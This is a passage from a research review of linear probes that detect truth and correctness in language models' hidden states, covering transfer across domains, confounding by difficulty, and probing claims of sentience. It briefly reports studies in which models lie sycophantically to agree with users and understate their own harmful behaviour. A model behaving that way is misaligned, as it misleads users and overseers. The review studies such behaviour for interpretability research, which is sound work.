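| the test set's own domain | 0.82 (0.05) | 0.84 (0.03) | 0.80 (0.10) | 0.67 (0.07) |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the probes transfer well within mathematics but not reliably between mathematics and logic. The contrast is smaller after accounting for how difficult each target dataset is. The MATH probe scores 0.63 on logic, where a probe trained on logic scores only 0.67, so the MATH probe keeps 76% of the achievable improvement over chance. The logic probe keeps 71% on MATH, but the GSM8K probe keeps just 35% on logic. Transfer can also fail within mathematics. In another model, QwQ-32B, the MATH probe scored 0.55 on GSM8K.

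The calibration errors on AIME are large for every transferred probe, including the logic probe, which has an AUROC of 0.81. A difference in base rates could explain much of this error. About 77% of the intermediate answers in the MATH training data were correct, compared with only about 12% on the AIME test, as inferred from the AIME-trained probe's accuracy, precision and recall. Even a probe with invariant scores would be badly calibrated after such a change.

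### How much of the score is difficulty?

A probe can predict errors by detecting which problems are hard, just as it can by detecting a question's subject. Suppose a model solves each problem in one half of a set 90% of the time and each problem in the other half 10% of the time. A probe that detects only which half a problem belongs to has an AUROC of 0.90, although it can't distinguish a correct attempt from a wrong one at the same problem.

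Now suppose that in another domain the success rates are 60% and 40%. The same probe recognises hard problems just as well, but its AUROC is 0.60. A transfer matrix would show a fall of 0.30 even though the probe's scores had not changed.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, expresses the general point as a formula. If λ is the share of correct–wrong pairs in which both attempts are at the same problem, then

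pooled AUROC = λ × AUROC within problems + (1 − λ) × AUROC between problems

A score that depends only on the problem has a within-problem AUROC of exactly 0.5. Obeso and colleagues' test on MATH has one attempt per problem, so λ is 0 and its pooled AUROCs contain no within-problem comparisons. We therefore can't tell from them whether the probes detect mistakes in a solution or signs that the problem was hard.

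Problem difficulty alone can produce a high AUROC on real data. Bulut predicted whether each of 192,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1 would succeed, using only the success rate of the model's other attempts at the same problem, and got an AUROC of 0.873. Bulut also closely reproduced a published experiment in which a probe predicts success from the first few tokens of a solution. After four tokens, the probe's AUROC was 0.849 across all problems pooled together, but 0.496, about chance, among solutions to the same problem. Bulut doesn't rule out that hidden states sometimes contain information about a particular attempt, and notes that the result may differ at intermediate answers, where Zhang and colleagues read the hidden states.

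Their probe becomes more accurate as the model approaches an answer. It classified about 65% of cases correctly a tenth of the way through an attempt, 69% halfway and 79% at the end. The problem stays the same throughout, so its difficulty alone probably doesn't explain the gain, although the model's estimate of that difficulty may also improve as it works.

Comparing a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question removes the effect of difficulty, but other confounds can remain. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) made this comparison for 237 pairs, using hidden states from the first 48 tokens. In the 185 pairs where the model committed to the incorrect answer earlier than to the correct one, the probe picked the correct answer 76% of the time. In the other 52 pairs, it did so 52% of the time, which is close to chance. The probe may have been detecting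 how early the model committed to an answer.

Before the model starts writing, a probe can detect almost nothing but difficulty. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on mathematics itself and applied them before the model answered. Averaged over GSM8K, MATH and AIME, the probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.64 to 0.85. The hidden states therefore contain some information about success on mathematics that the trivia probe didn't detect.

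Lugoloobi and colleagues also compared two kinds of difficulty on about 4,000 competition problems. The probes' predictions had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with how hard the problems were for students, but only 0.40 to 0.64 with how often the model succeeded. When they let GPT-OSS-20B reason for longer, its success rate rose from 87% to 92%, while the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. The probe is applied before the model starts reasoning, so it is less informative when more of the outcome depends on that reasoning.

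### What could reconcile the results

The experiments differ in several ways at once.

| Study | When the probe reads | Trained on | AUROC on multi-step mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | before the answer | trivia | 0.50–0.60 |
| Lugoloobi and colleagues | before the answer | mathematics | 0.64–0.85 |
| Obeso and colleagues | throughout the solution | long factual answers and trivia | 0.85–0.86 |
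| Zhang and colleagues, 8B model | at each intermediate answer | GSM8K or MATH | 0.80–0.84 on those two sets |

An explanation based on timing fits the pattern best. While reading a question, a model can often retrieve a fact or detect that it lacks one, but it can't predict whether it will make a mistake partway through a calculation it hasn't begun. The true and false statements of Poulis and colleagues also fit this explanation, because the model has to check a statement such as A3 while reading it and can't write down intermediate results.

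Further support comes from *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether a probe could identify the correct option in a multiple-choice question before the model answered. For Qwen2.5-7B, a probe on the best layer beat always choosing the most common option by 69 percentage points on science questions and 22 on biomedical ones, compared with 18 on logic and 11 on mathematics. For two other models, the probe's accuracy on logic and mathematics was close to that baseline. Swapping the prompts between the two kinds of task did not remove the gap.

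Training data also matter, since probes trained on mathematics detected a signal before the answer that the trivia probe missed. The layer may matter too. Obeso and colleagues read hidden states about 95% of the way through the model, later than most of the layers Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used. No published experiment seems to have varied these factors one at a time. A simple experiment would apply the trivia probe and the entity probe to the same problems at the same layer, testing each at the end of the question and at the end of the solution.

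Arithmetic may still differ in ways that these factors don't cover. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on 25 reasoning tasks to distinguish recovering states from failed ones in written reasoning. In Llama 3.1 8B, transfer among logical, temporal, spatial, causal and linguistic tasks had AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.75, while transfer to or from arithmetic had 0.55 to 0.63. The paper suggests that arithmetic may be harder and need more steps. In Qwen 2.5 7B, transfer to causal tasks was at least as poor, at 0.52 to 0.57, even when the probes were trained on other causal tasks. Three of the causal tasks were among the hardest for that model's probes, so difficult tasks can have low transfer even when they involve no arithmetic.

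### Matching difficulty before comparing domains

If a probe performs differently on trivia and arithmetic, testers should vary the subject and the number of steps separately before attributing the gap to either. This requires at least four sets of statements, with single-step and multi-step sets for each subject.

| | One step | Several steps |
|---|---|---|
| Geography | Paris is in France | exactly two of these five cities are in Germany |
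| Arithmetic | 37 + 15 = 52 | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 |

Training a probe on each set and testing it on the other three shows whether performance falls when the subject changes, when the number of steps changes, or only when both do. The sets need the same prompt, similar lengths, and the same format. Format matters because *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) found that a probe could distinguish three kinds of reasoning with 100% accuracy from the layout of the tasks alone.

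When the model writes its own answers, the tester can measure difficulty by sampling perhaps ten answers to each question. For each answer being scored, the success rate of the other nine serves as the measure of difficulty. The tester then groups questions from both domains into bands by success rate. Within each band, the tester compares the scores of correct answers across domains, and separately compares the scores of incorrect answers. The Mantel–Haenszel procedure uses the same matching, which works only in bands that contain questions from both domains.

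A model can be right equally often on two questions without believing its answers equally strongly. It might get a date right half the time because it is guessing between two years, and a long sum right half the time because it makes errors carrying out a method it knows. A belief probe could reasonably give those answers different scores. For a correctness probe, a useful second check is to compare right and wrong answers to the same question within each domain, provided the tester also matches them on how early in the response the answer becomes fixed.

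If the gap disappears after matching for difficulty, the probe will still do worse on arithmetic in ordinary use, because the problems there are harder. But applying the probe later, after the model has computed the answer, may then help more than training it on more arithmetic.

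## Evidence from questions about the model itself

A probe that predicts whether a model will answer correctly, before the model starts writing, might detect that the question is hard for every model or that this particular model lacks the answer. Only the second involves self-knowledge, in the limited sense that the hidden states contain information about what the model itself can do. Statements about what the model is, such as "you are conscious", raise a further problem because nobody knows whether some of them are true.

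### Recognising a name

Models seem to represent whether they have facts stored about a name. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and unknown if it got all of them wrong. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. They scored each direction by how well its activity separated known from unknown names in the entity type where it did worst, so that a good average couldn't hide a failure on songs, for example. They then chose the directions with the best scores. One of these is active on "12 Angry Men", and another on the invented title "20 Angry Men".

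These directions affect what the model does. Adding the unknown-name direction to the hidden states made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuse almost every question about unknown entities, and could also make it refuse a question about a famous basketball player. But when Ferrando and colleagues asked the model whether it was sure it knew an entity, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones.

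All four types involve retrieving facts about a name, and Ferrando and colleagues caution that the mechanism may be specific to factual recall. Recognising a name also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA-3-8B to refuse questions that had produced unassociated errors, which don't draw on anything the model learned about the subject. The model then refused 82% of new questions of that kind, compared with 28% of questions that had produced associated errors and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly. It could learn to refuse when it recalled nothing, but not when it recalled something wrong. The trivia probe of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues may have the same limitation, since its scores correlated strongly with "I don't know" answers.

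### Comparing a model's states with another model's

If a model's hidden states contain information that only it has, a probe on those states should predict its success better than a probe on a different model reading the same question. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested this with Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B. For each model, they trained one probe on its own states at the end of the question and others on the states of outside models. All the probes learned to predict whether the first model answered correctly. Three datasets contained factual questions (TriviaQA, Mintaka and HotpotQA) and two contained mathematics problems (MATH and GSM1K).

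On the full test sets, a model's own states gave no clear advantage in predicting its success. Gemma's states predicted its success on factual questions slightly better than other models' states did, but they were usually also the best at predicting other models' success, so Gemma may simply represent questions in more useful detail.

Agreement between the models could hide an advantage of probing a model's own states. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems, so if an outside model's states indicate whether that model will answer correctly, they will usually also indicate whether the first model will. To remove this effect, Ashuach and colleagues tested the same trained probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. The table shows the AUROC of the probe on the model's own states minus that of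 the best outside probe, averaged over layers. The results come from a later run that added a larger model, Qwen 3 32B. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

| Model | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.023 | 0.034* | 0.025* | −0.010 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.032* | 0.018* | 0.020* | −0.011 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.016 | 0.015* | 0.015* | −0.004 |
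| Qwen 3 32B | 0.000 | 0.022* | 0.015* | −0.009 |

In the main experiment, with three models, the advantage was significant in all nine factual comparisons and absent in mathematics. Ashuach and colleagues describe it as about 5%, but this isn't a difference in AUROC. It is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score:

share closed = (own − outside) / (1 − outside)

For Gemma on TriviaQA, the difference of 0.034 is 6.8% of the distance between the outside probe's AUROC and a perfect 1.0, so the outside probe must have had an AUROC of 0.50 and Gemma's own probe 0.53. By the same calculation, probes on the models' own states had AUROCs between about 0.48 and 0.57 on TriviaQA and HotpotQA. When two models disagree, a model's own states therefore provide very little information about whether it is the one that is right.

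The test also puts the outside probe at a disadvantage. On these questions, a sign that the outside model will succeed is a sign that the first model will fail, but the full training data taught the probe to read it as a sign that the first model will succeed. The outside probe could therefore fall below 0.5 and score lower than a probe that has found no private information. Even so, this can happen only if the outside model's states contain information about its own success. The gap is therefore good evidence that factual questions produce some private information, though not that every model tested has it.

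### What the contrast implies for the construct

Suppose D is how easy a question is for models of this size, and R is whether this model can retrieve what it needs. The part of a probe's score that predicts success is then roughly

S = aD + bR

Ashuach and colleagues' results suggest that b is small but positive for facts and close to zero for mathematics. If two trivia questions are equally easy, the probe gives a slightly higher score to the one whose answer the model has stored. A high score in mathematics means only that models like this one tend to solve such problems. The two probes could still have the same AUROC, and a reader who took both scores to mean that the model knows the answer would be wrong about the mathematics score.

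This is evidence about the information available in each domain. It doesn't show how a probe trained on trivia would perform on mathematics, because Ashuach and colleagues trained a new probe on each dataset. Their probes also read the model's states before it began its response, which could run to 2,048 tokens of working on a mathematics problem but only 32 tokens on a factual question. The timing of the probe may therefore explain the contrast here too.

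Results from a spatial puzzle support this explanation. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a model judges whether an ant that follows a series of moves on a grid ends up at a given position. When the path was too long for the model to track silently, a probe scored 0.58 and the model's own output scored 0.54. On short paths, which the model could partly work out, the probe scored 0.70 and the output 0.59. These results compare the probe with the model's output, not with other models, but they suggest that hidden states can contain extra information about reasoning once the model has done some of it. The paper also found that ten features of the visible answer matched or beat hidden-state probes when models wrote their own answers, so testers should include such a baseline.

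### Asking models whether they are sentient

Questions about the model's own nature are further from a truth probe's training data. Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, asked eight open models, with 0.6 to 120 billion parameters, whether they were sentient. Being sentient here means roughly being conscious and having experiences that feel good or bad. They used 51 general questions (such as "Is it true that you have subjective experiences?"), 82 about emotions and 63 about the senses. Each question had versions about "you", about language models and about humans, and each version had a negation.

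Kaiser and Enderby then used three classifiers to test whether the models' answers matched what their hidden states represented as true. One used logistic regression, another used the difference of means, and the third separated truth from polarity, as Bürger and colleagues do. They trained the classifiers on questions of the same form with known answers, such as whether humans can get bruises (they can) or whether language models can secrete digital pheromones (they can't).

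A classifier trained on honest answers might learn only to predict whether the model will say "yes". To prevent this, the team added copies of the questions with instructions to always answer "yes" or always answer "no". They also added 100 questions on whether the model knew about subjects such as making drugs or weapons. They assumed it did, although its safety training might lead it to deny this.

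Only logistic regression worked well on the forced answers. When Qwen 3 32B had to say that it was sentient, the difference-of-means classifier's average score rose from about 0.15 to 0.79, while logistic regression stayed below 0.25. Logistic regression also gave scores near 1 when the model denied knowing about fraud or hacking, topics that were not in the classifier's training data.

This last result may have a simpler explanation. The added training questions all asked whether the model had knowledge of something, and the assumed answer was always yes. The classifier may therefore have learned to associate that wording with "yes", and the test questions used the same wording. Testing the classifier on similar questions whose true answer is no, such as whether the model has knowledge of what the user ate for breakfast, would distinguish between the two explanations.

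On the general questions, every large model answered that humans are sentient and mostly answered that it is not. The logistic regression classifier's outputs were consistent with these answers. For Qwen 3 32B without step-by-step reasoning, the average probability of "yes" to questions about its own sentience was 0.12, and the classifier's average was 0.07. When Kaiser and Enderby instead trained the classifier on ordinary questions about cities, animals and general knowledge, its average was 0.06.

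### What a negation can show without an answer key

Kaiser and Enderby suggest that this stability supports uniformity, the standard that one way of decoding belief should work across subjects. The stability shows that classifiers trained on quite different subjects agree about sentience questions. But classifiers can agree with each other and still work less well on these questions than on others, and the results on negated questions suggest that these classifiers do.

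If a score has intercept ν and loading λ, and T is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, then on average

score for the statement = ν + λT

score for its negation = ν + λ(1 − T)

If a classifier's outputs are coherent probabilities, its scores for a statement and its negation add up to 1, whichever is true. The table gives the averages for Qwen 3 32B. The last row gives the averages after the model was prompted to focus on its own processing.

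| Training questions | About humans | About language models | About "you" |
|---|---|---|---|
| similar to the test questions | 0.98 + 0.08 = 1.06 | 0.04 + 0.86 = 0.90 | 0.07 + 0.65 = 0.72 |
| ordinary facts | 0.98 + 0.04 = 1.02 | 0.06 + 0.84 = 0.90 | 0.06 + 0.63 = 0.69 |
| similar, after the self-focus prompt | 0.65 + 0.01 = 0.66 | 0.00 + 0.20 = 0.20 | 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08 |

Humans are sentient, so T is 1 for them, and the first row gives a loading of 0.90. If the model is not sentient, its loading for questions about itself is 0.65 − 0.07 = 0.58. The classifier trained on ordinary facts shows a similar gap, with loadings of 0.94 and 0.57. The difference between domains therefore persists across training sets, and scalar invariance fails even if all the models' denials are correct.

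Both classifiers have the shortfall, so its cause is probably how the model processes the questions. Asked whether there is "no inner life" to its thinking, Qwen with reasoning switched on reasoned that it is not a conscious being but then answered "no", apparently because it mishandled the negation. After the self-focus prompt, the classifier scores both "you are conscious" and "you are not conscious" as false, so its low scores there aren't evidence of what the model believes.

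Comparing a statement with its negation can't show whether the classifier scores false statements higher than true ones in this domain. The scores 0.07 and 0.65 fit T = 0 with a loading of 0.58 and T = 1 with a loading of −0.58 equally well. Testers can normally use gold labels to rule out a reversal like the one Vicidomini found on negated facts. Questions about sentience have no gold labels, so a tester can only argue that a reversal is unlikely because none occurs on similar questions with known answers.

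The questions about the senses are also ambiguous. The written reasoning shows that the models often took "you" to mean the user or people in general. When GPT-OSS-20b was asked about its own non-visual senses, its average probability of "yes" was 0.56, compared with 0.04 when it was asked the same about language models. Its classifier averages were 0.63 and 0.08. When asked whether it could hear rhythm in music, Qwen discussed human hearing and answered "yes". Qwen probably did consider its answer true, as the classifier indicated, but the answer was about people. Naming the model in each question would help prevent this misreading.

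### Choosing anchors

A tester who has no gold labels for a domain might use the model's own answers as labels. *Telling FIBS* (2026) did this for two-choice questions about a model's architecture and training, and states that the labels measure consistency with the model's stated beliefs about itself. The model's answers matched the original answer key on 69% of the questions. If that key is correct, a perfect truth probe would get only 69% accuracy against the new labels, while a probe that predicted the model's answers would get 100%.

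Anchors are a better option. For a sentience test, these would be statements about the model that people can check, such as whether it can process images, how many layers it has, or whether it can multiply four-digit numbers without writing out the steps. The tester would compare a trivia-trained probe's scores on true anchors with its scores on true trivia, and do the same for false ones. A matching intercept and loading would support applying the probe to other statements about the model.

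The argument is weaker if something could distort the scores on sentience but not those on the anchors. Models have seen many texts in which an AI says it has no feelings. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) points out that a high probability of "feelings" after "As an AI language model, I don't have" shows only that the phrase is well established, not what the model believes. There is no comparable stock phrase about the number of layers. Good anchors would therefore include statements that models habitually deny but that are sometimes true.

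Measuring a model's behaviour can show whether statements about it are true. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, had models predict their own behaviour on nine tests. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer when a user disagreed, whatever the subject, but its actual rate varied between subjects. On tests where a high rate means harmful behaviour, the rates models gave for themselves were on average 0.15 lower than those they gave for AI agents in general. Researchers can therefore check whether a statement such as "you sometimes give up a correct answer when a user disagrees" is true of a model that habitually denies it. If a probe gives high scores to the true statements despite the model's denials, its low scores on claims of sentience become more informative.

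Blandfort and Pawar also found that models' descriptions of themselves are mostly generic. Even when a model was given the exact test questions, its predictions about itself had an average correlation of only 0.24 with its behaviour. The correlation was similar for its predictions about AI agents in general (0.28) and higher for the average of other models' predictions about themselves (0.35). A probe applied to "you are conscious" may similarly be measuring what the model has learned about AI systems in general. Kaiser and Enderby's results fit this, since Qwen gave nearly the same answers about itself as about language models.

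Researchers can create some internal states on purpose, which gives them another way to check what a model says about itself. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) induced a "pain" state in a model's hidden states. The state changed the model's behaviour, and a classifier could still detect it where the model formed its answer. Yet the model reported the state no more often than in matched control runs, with one exception, where the excess was 2.2 percentage points. If a truth probe classified the model's denial of this state as true, it would be right about what the model represents as true but wrong about the state. Kaiser and Enderby make the same distinction, noting that a model can be truthful about its sentience and still lack accurate self-knowledge.

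A binary probe's scores can also be ambiguous. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* points out that a score of 0.5 could mean that the model is uncertain or that the probe can't separate true from false statements in that case. A classifier with a third class for "neither" would be better suited to claims about sentience.

### When two probes agree

Agreement between two probes is useful only to the extent that they make different errors. Suppose each probe rejects 10% of true statements and 90% of false ones, and both reject the statement that a model is conscious. If their errors are independent, this result is 81 times as likely when the statement is false as when it is true, but only 9 times as likely if the probes always make the same errors.

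| Correlation between errors | Both reject a false statement | Both reject a true statement | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81% | 1% | 81 |
| 0.5 | 85.5% | 5.5% | 16 |
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 9 |

If the two probes' errors are perfectly correlated, the second probe adds nothing and the ratio stays at 9, the same as for one probe. Asking 51 similar questions doesn't help much if the same habitual denial affects all of them. The 10% error rate comes from statements with known answers, so even the last row is correct only if the probes work equally well on statements about sentience.

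Medical researchers have a similar problem when they compare diagnostic tests for a disease that no test detects with certainty. Two yes-or-no tests on one population give four combinations of results, and so three independent counts. But there are five unknowns: how common the disease is, how often each test detects it, and how often each test clears a healthy patient. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* explains that three tests give seven independent counts and seven unknowns, so a solution is possible if the tests' errors are independent.

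Another solution is to use two tests on two populations, which gives six counts and six unknowns. *Latent class evaluation of the performance of serological tests* uses this design for a livestock disease and lists its assumptions. The disease must be more common in one population, the tests' errors must be independent, and each test must be equally accurate in both populations. Someone comparing trivia questions with questions about sentience can't assume equal accuracy, because that is what they are trying to find out.

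Checking how well the model fits does not reliably reveal shared errors. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated four tests, two of which tended to miss the same patients. A model that assumed independent errors overestimated how often those two tests detected the disease, by a median of 0.094. A standard plot for finding such pairs flagged the right pair in 12% of the simulations and a wrong pair in 65%. When shared errors are likely, *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) calculates a range of possible accuracies instead of a single figure.

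For sentience questions, a probe on another model's states would be more informative than another probe on the same states. The tester could ask a second model the same questions, naming the first model in each, and train a probe on the second model's states to predict the first probe's scores. If this probe predicts the scores as well as one trained on the first model's own states, the scores probably reflect what models have learned about AI in general. As in Ashuach and colleagues' experiments, the comparison should focus on questions where the two models give different answers about themselves.

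## Whether failed transfer shows different constructs

Much of the evidence that probes measure different things in different domains comes from failed transfer, where a probe that works in one domain performs close to chance in another. Researchers' conclusions about these failures conflict more than their experimental results do. Some conclude that models represent truth separately for each kind of task. Others think that models have a shared truth direction that probes trained on narrow data miss.

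### How the dispute began

In 2024 Hadas Orgad and colleagues trained probes on many question-answering datasets and tested each probe on the other datasets. According to *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026), these probes transferred between similar tasks, such as two sets of factual questions, but failed between tasks that need different skills. Orgad's team concluded that models encode several distinct notions of truthfulness.

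Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained probes on many datasets at once and reached a more optimistic conclusion in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*. They collected 49 datasets covering 17 tasks and kept three whole tasks for testing: short factual answers, news summaries and sentence completion. The table shows the average accuracy on the eight test datasets for Llama 2 7B, where guessing scores 50%.

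| Training data | Logistic regression | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA only | 54.4% | 50.7% |
| 41 datasets from the 14 other tasks | 69.2% | 70.5% |
| plus other datasets for the test task | 71.4% | 69.5% |
| plus the test dataset itself | 79.1% | 71.6% |

Accuracy generally rose with the number of training tasks, but ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800.

Logistic regression gains ten points on average when it can train on the test tasks and datasets, but much of this gain comes from two sets of news summaries, where accuracy rises from 64% to 90% and from 81% to 96%. A GPT-4 model apparently wrote the false summaries, so the probe may have learned to recognise that model's style rather than truth signals specific to those datasets. On the other six datasets, the average rises only from 68% to 74%.

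### Seven tasks with little transfer

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, argue that no shared direction exists. Three models answered questions from seven datasets, and another language model graded the answers. Four datasets cover general topics (Natural Questions, SimpleQA, TriviaQA and SQuAD), one covers biology (BioASQ), and two contain math word problems (SVAMP and GSM8K). For each dataset, the team trained a logistic probe on hidden states from the end of the answer. The main results are for the last layer of Qwen 2.5 7B.

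Probes for TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA worked on one another's questions, but most other transfers failed. Most pairs of probes also had different directions, with a cosine below 0.5, although the cosine between the TriviaQA and Natural Questions probes was above 0.7. When a penalty forced the probes to use few coordinates of the hidden state, most pairs shared less than 15% of those coordinates.

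Azizian and colleagues then trained a probe on six tasks and tested it on the seventh. It performed substantially worse than a probe trained on the seventh task. A more complex classifier, which could select among 16 small neural networks for each answer, did no better, even when the team used the seventh task to choose its settings. The false-acceptance rate on the seventh task also varied widely. With the default threshold, the linear probe accepted 34% of wrong answers on average, but the 80th percentile of this rate across tasks and repeated runs was 69%.

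The word "orthogonal" in the title overstates the geometric evidence. A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. Hidden states in this model have 3,584 dimensions, so the cosine of two random directions is usually within about 0.03 of zero, and a cosine of 0.2 would be too large to attribute to chance. The small overlap between sparse probes is also weak evidence, since Vaddi and Vaddi found that even retraining on the same domain can select quite different neurons.

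### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues argue that models have both general and domain-specific truth directions. They wrote true and false statements of four kinds, with about 1,200 of each:

- definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides"
- empirical, such as the boiling point of water
- logical, such as a valid or invalid inference
- fictional, such as who carried the ring in *The Lord of the Rings*

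A fifth set contained judgments about whether actions are wrong. On Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any of these five sets worked well on the others. For example, the probe trained on definitional statements had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical ones. These results may be slightly optimistic, because the team chose the layer and type of probe based on how well probes transferred between the same five sets.

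They also built two sets of lies. For sycophantic lies, they asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked them again with a biography of an expert user who preferred a particular answer. They counted a response as a lie if the model changed its original answer to agree with the user, which happened 8.5% of the time. They paired each lie with an honest response to the same question and biography, but with the user preferring the model's original answer.

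In the expectation-inverted set, true and false statements follow the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". Ying and colleagues label the true statements as lies because the user has asked for falsehoods.

Probes trained on the five kinds of truth had an AUROC of about 0.55 on both sets of lies. But a single probe trained on all the domains did about as well on each domain as the best individual probe, so Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists.

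The expectation-inverted set complicates this conclusion because it labels false statements as honest and true ones as dishonest. A joint probe that works on this set therefore can't be measuring truth. It may be measuring honesty towards the user, which here requires saying something false.

The reversed labels also help to explain the transfer results. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lies had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth. Reversing its scores gives an AUROC of 0.72, which suggests that the probe detected some of the ordinary truth signal. A probe trained on the five kinds of truth would have an AUROC near 0 on the expectation-inverted set if it measured truth regardless of the prompt. The observed value was about 0.55, which suggests that the instruction to pretend also changes the scores.

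The failure on sycophantic lies is harder to explain by the labels. Ying and colleagues got similar results when they kept only questions that the model had first answered correctly, so the lies were also false answers. The format could also cause the failure, because these responses all have the form "I believe the best answer is (A)", unlike the training statements. Testing the same probe on right and wrong answer letters without any user opinion would be a useful control.

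Fine-tuning also affects transfer to sycophantic lies. In the base versions of Llama 8B and 70B, which haven't been trained as chat assistants, probes for definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on these lies. In the chat versions, it was 0.59 for 8B and 0.62 for 70B. Qwen models showed a similar difference, but only when the probes were trained with a stronger penalty on large weights. A failed transfer therefore doesn't necessarily reflect a permanent difference between the domains, and testers should repeat the test whenever the model is fine-tuned.

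### Including or excluding the test domain

Ying's joint probe was trained on both kinds of lie that the individual probes had failed to detect, but Azizian's six-task probe had no training examples from the task it was tested on. When Azizian and colleagues included all seven tasks in training, the joint probe performed almost as well as the probes trained for each task. The two teams therefore got similar results from similar tests.

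Leaving the test domain out of training is stricter, and it matches the situation of someone who wants to use a probe where no labels exist. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results on this test than Azizian's team found. It compares probes trained only on TruthfulQA with probes trained on several datasets, always excluding the one used for testing. The table gives AUROCs averaged over three test sets: science questions, common-sense questions and factual claims to verify.

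| Model | TruthfulQA only | Several other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 0.660 | 0.905 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.394 | 0.806 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.648 | 0.799 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.509 | 0.561 |
| GPT-2 | 0.500 | 0.503 |

The GPT-2 models gained little, but it isn't clear why. Every model with fewer than a billion parameters was a base model and every larger one was instruction-tuned, so the effects of size and tuning can't be separated.

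The averages also leave out HaluEval, a dataset that combines questions, passages and answers. Cho and colleagues excluded it because its structure is so different, but that difference makes it a particularly demanding test of whether a direction is general. Probes trained on TruthfulQA had AUROCs of 0.18 to 0.47 on HaluEval, while probes trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99.

| Study | Joint probe trained on | Tested on | Result |
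|---|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues | all kinds of truth and both new kinds of lie | the same kinds | close to the best individual probes |
| Azizian and colleagues | seven tasks | the same tasks | slightly below probes for each task |
| Azizian and colleagues | six tasks | the seventh | well below a probe for that task |
| Liu and colleagues | 14 tasks | three other tasks | 69–70% accuracy |
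| Cho and colleagues | other datasets | a dataset left out of training | 0.73–0.91 in instruction-tuned models |

The remaining disagreement may arise partly because the probes measured different constructs. Liu's and Cho's probes scored correct and incorrect answers that the researchers supplied, as did Ying's probes for the five kinds of truth. Azizian's probes scored answers that the model wrote itself, and the difficulty of the task can also affect those scores. A model might represent the truth of supplied statements in one general way without having an equally general signal for its own mistakes.

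"Leave-one-out" can mean different things in different studies. In *Beyond In-Domain Detection* (2026), it means training on one dataset and testing on the other five, rather than training on every domain except the test domain.

### Why joint success does not prove one construct

Suppose a model represents truth in trivia along one axis of its hidden states and truth in law along a perpendicular axis. True statements are at +1 on their domain's axis and false ones at −1. The other domain's axis carries no information about them, and both axes have random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5.

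A trivia probe reads only the trivia axis. The gap between true and false trivia is 2, so its AUROC there is

Φ(2 / (0.5 × √2)) = Φ(2.83) = 0.998

In law, the same probe picks up only noise, so its AUROC is 0.5. The law probe also has an AUROC of 0.5 in the other domain. Adding the two axes together keeps the gap between true and false statements at 2 in each domain, but the noise from both axes raises the standard deviation to 0.71. The AUROC is therefore Φ(2), or 0.98, in both domains.

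This joint probe works almost perfectly, although the model has no shared representation of truth. It also satisfies measurement invariance, because its scores average +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones in both domains, with the same noise. But if truth in medicine lies along a third axis, the probe's AUROC on medical statements is 0.5.

Psychologists make a similar distinction between measures that share a common cause and composites, which combine separate things. Several thermometers in one room agree because they all respond to the same temperature, so another working thermometer should agree too. An index of social status that adds up income, education and occupation is a composite, and a person's income can rise without any change in their education. The sum of the trivia and law axes is also a composite. It can be a useful score for trivia and law, but its success there gives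 no reason to expect it to work in medicine.

Adding unrelated axes lowers the joint probe's AUROC less when there is less noise. With seven domains in the same example, the AUROC would be 0.86. If the noise were 0.2 instead of 0.5, the AUROC would be 0.996, so a probe could score almost perfectly in many domains and still be a composite of unrelated axes.

Azizian's results fit this picture quite well. A single probe trained on all seven tasks worked about as well as the sum of seven probes trained separately. Azizian and colleagues take this as evidence that the separate probes' directions are nearly perpendicular, because they expect overlapping directions to interfere when added. But adding the probes strengthens any component that points the same way in all of them.

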